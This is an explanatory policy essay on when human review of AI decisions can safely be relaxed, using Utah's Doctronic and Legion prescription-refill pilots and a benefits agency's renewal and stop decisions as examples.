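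The overall result can also be good when reviewers have checked very few cases of a particular type. Utah corrected this problem in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Originally, review could be relaxed after 250 prescriptions in total. If 240 of them had been for common blood pressure drugs, review of another group of drugs could have been relaxed after only ten checks. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions to be reviewed in each group.

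The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets higher thresholds for psychiatric refills by another company, Legion. Agreement must exceed 98 percent on the first 250 requests and 99 percent on the next 1,000. Stricter limits suit the higher stakes, but Legion would still pass with nine disagreements in those 1,000 requests, even if all nine concerned patients with early signs of mania.

Harm that develops slowly is the hardest to detect. In a letter about the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep getting refills without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment "for months or years", and called for the program's immediate suspension. A physician who checks one refill at a time may reasonably approve each one. To find such harm, someone has to follow patients over time and compare them with similar patients who see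 a doctor. Nolla's weekly check-ins should help, as long as somebody also follows up with patients who stop replying.

Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous in staged pilots like Utah's. That is a fair description, but occasional review can be enough if mistakes are mild and reversible and the sample is large enough to find them. Using the wrong acne cream for a week usually causes mild, reversible harm, but going without rent money for a week may cause serious or lasting harm.

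The benefits agency should therefore relax review sooner for some decisions than for others. It could soon move to random checks of renewals that the tool recommends, where a mistake costs the agency money. An officer should still review every proposed stop, because a wrongful stop harms the claimant and because in the EU a stop that nobody reviews would again be a solely automated decision. Where the agency does relax review, it should return to full review if the tool is updated, the law changes or the catch rate falls, until new tests justify relaxing it again.
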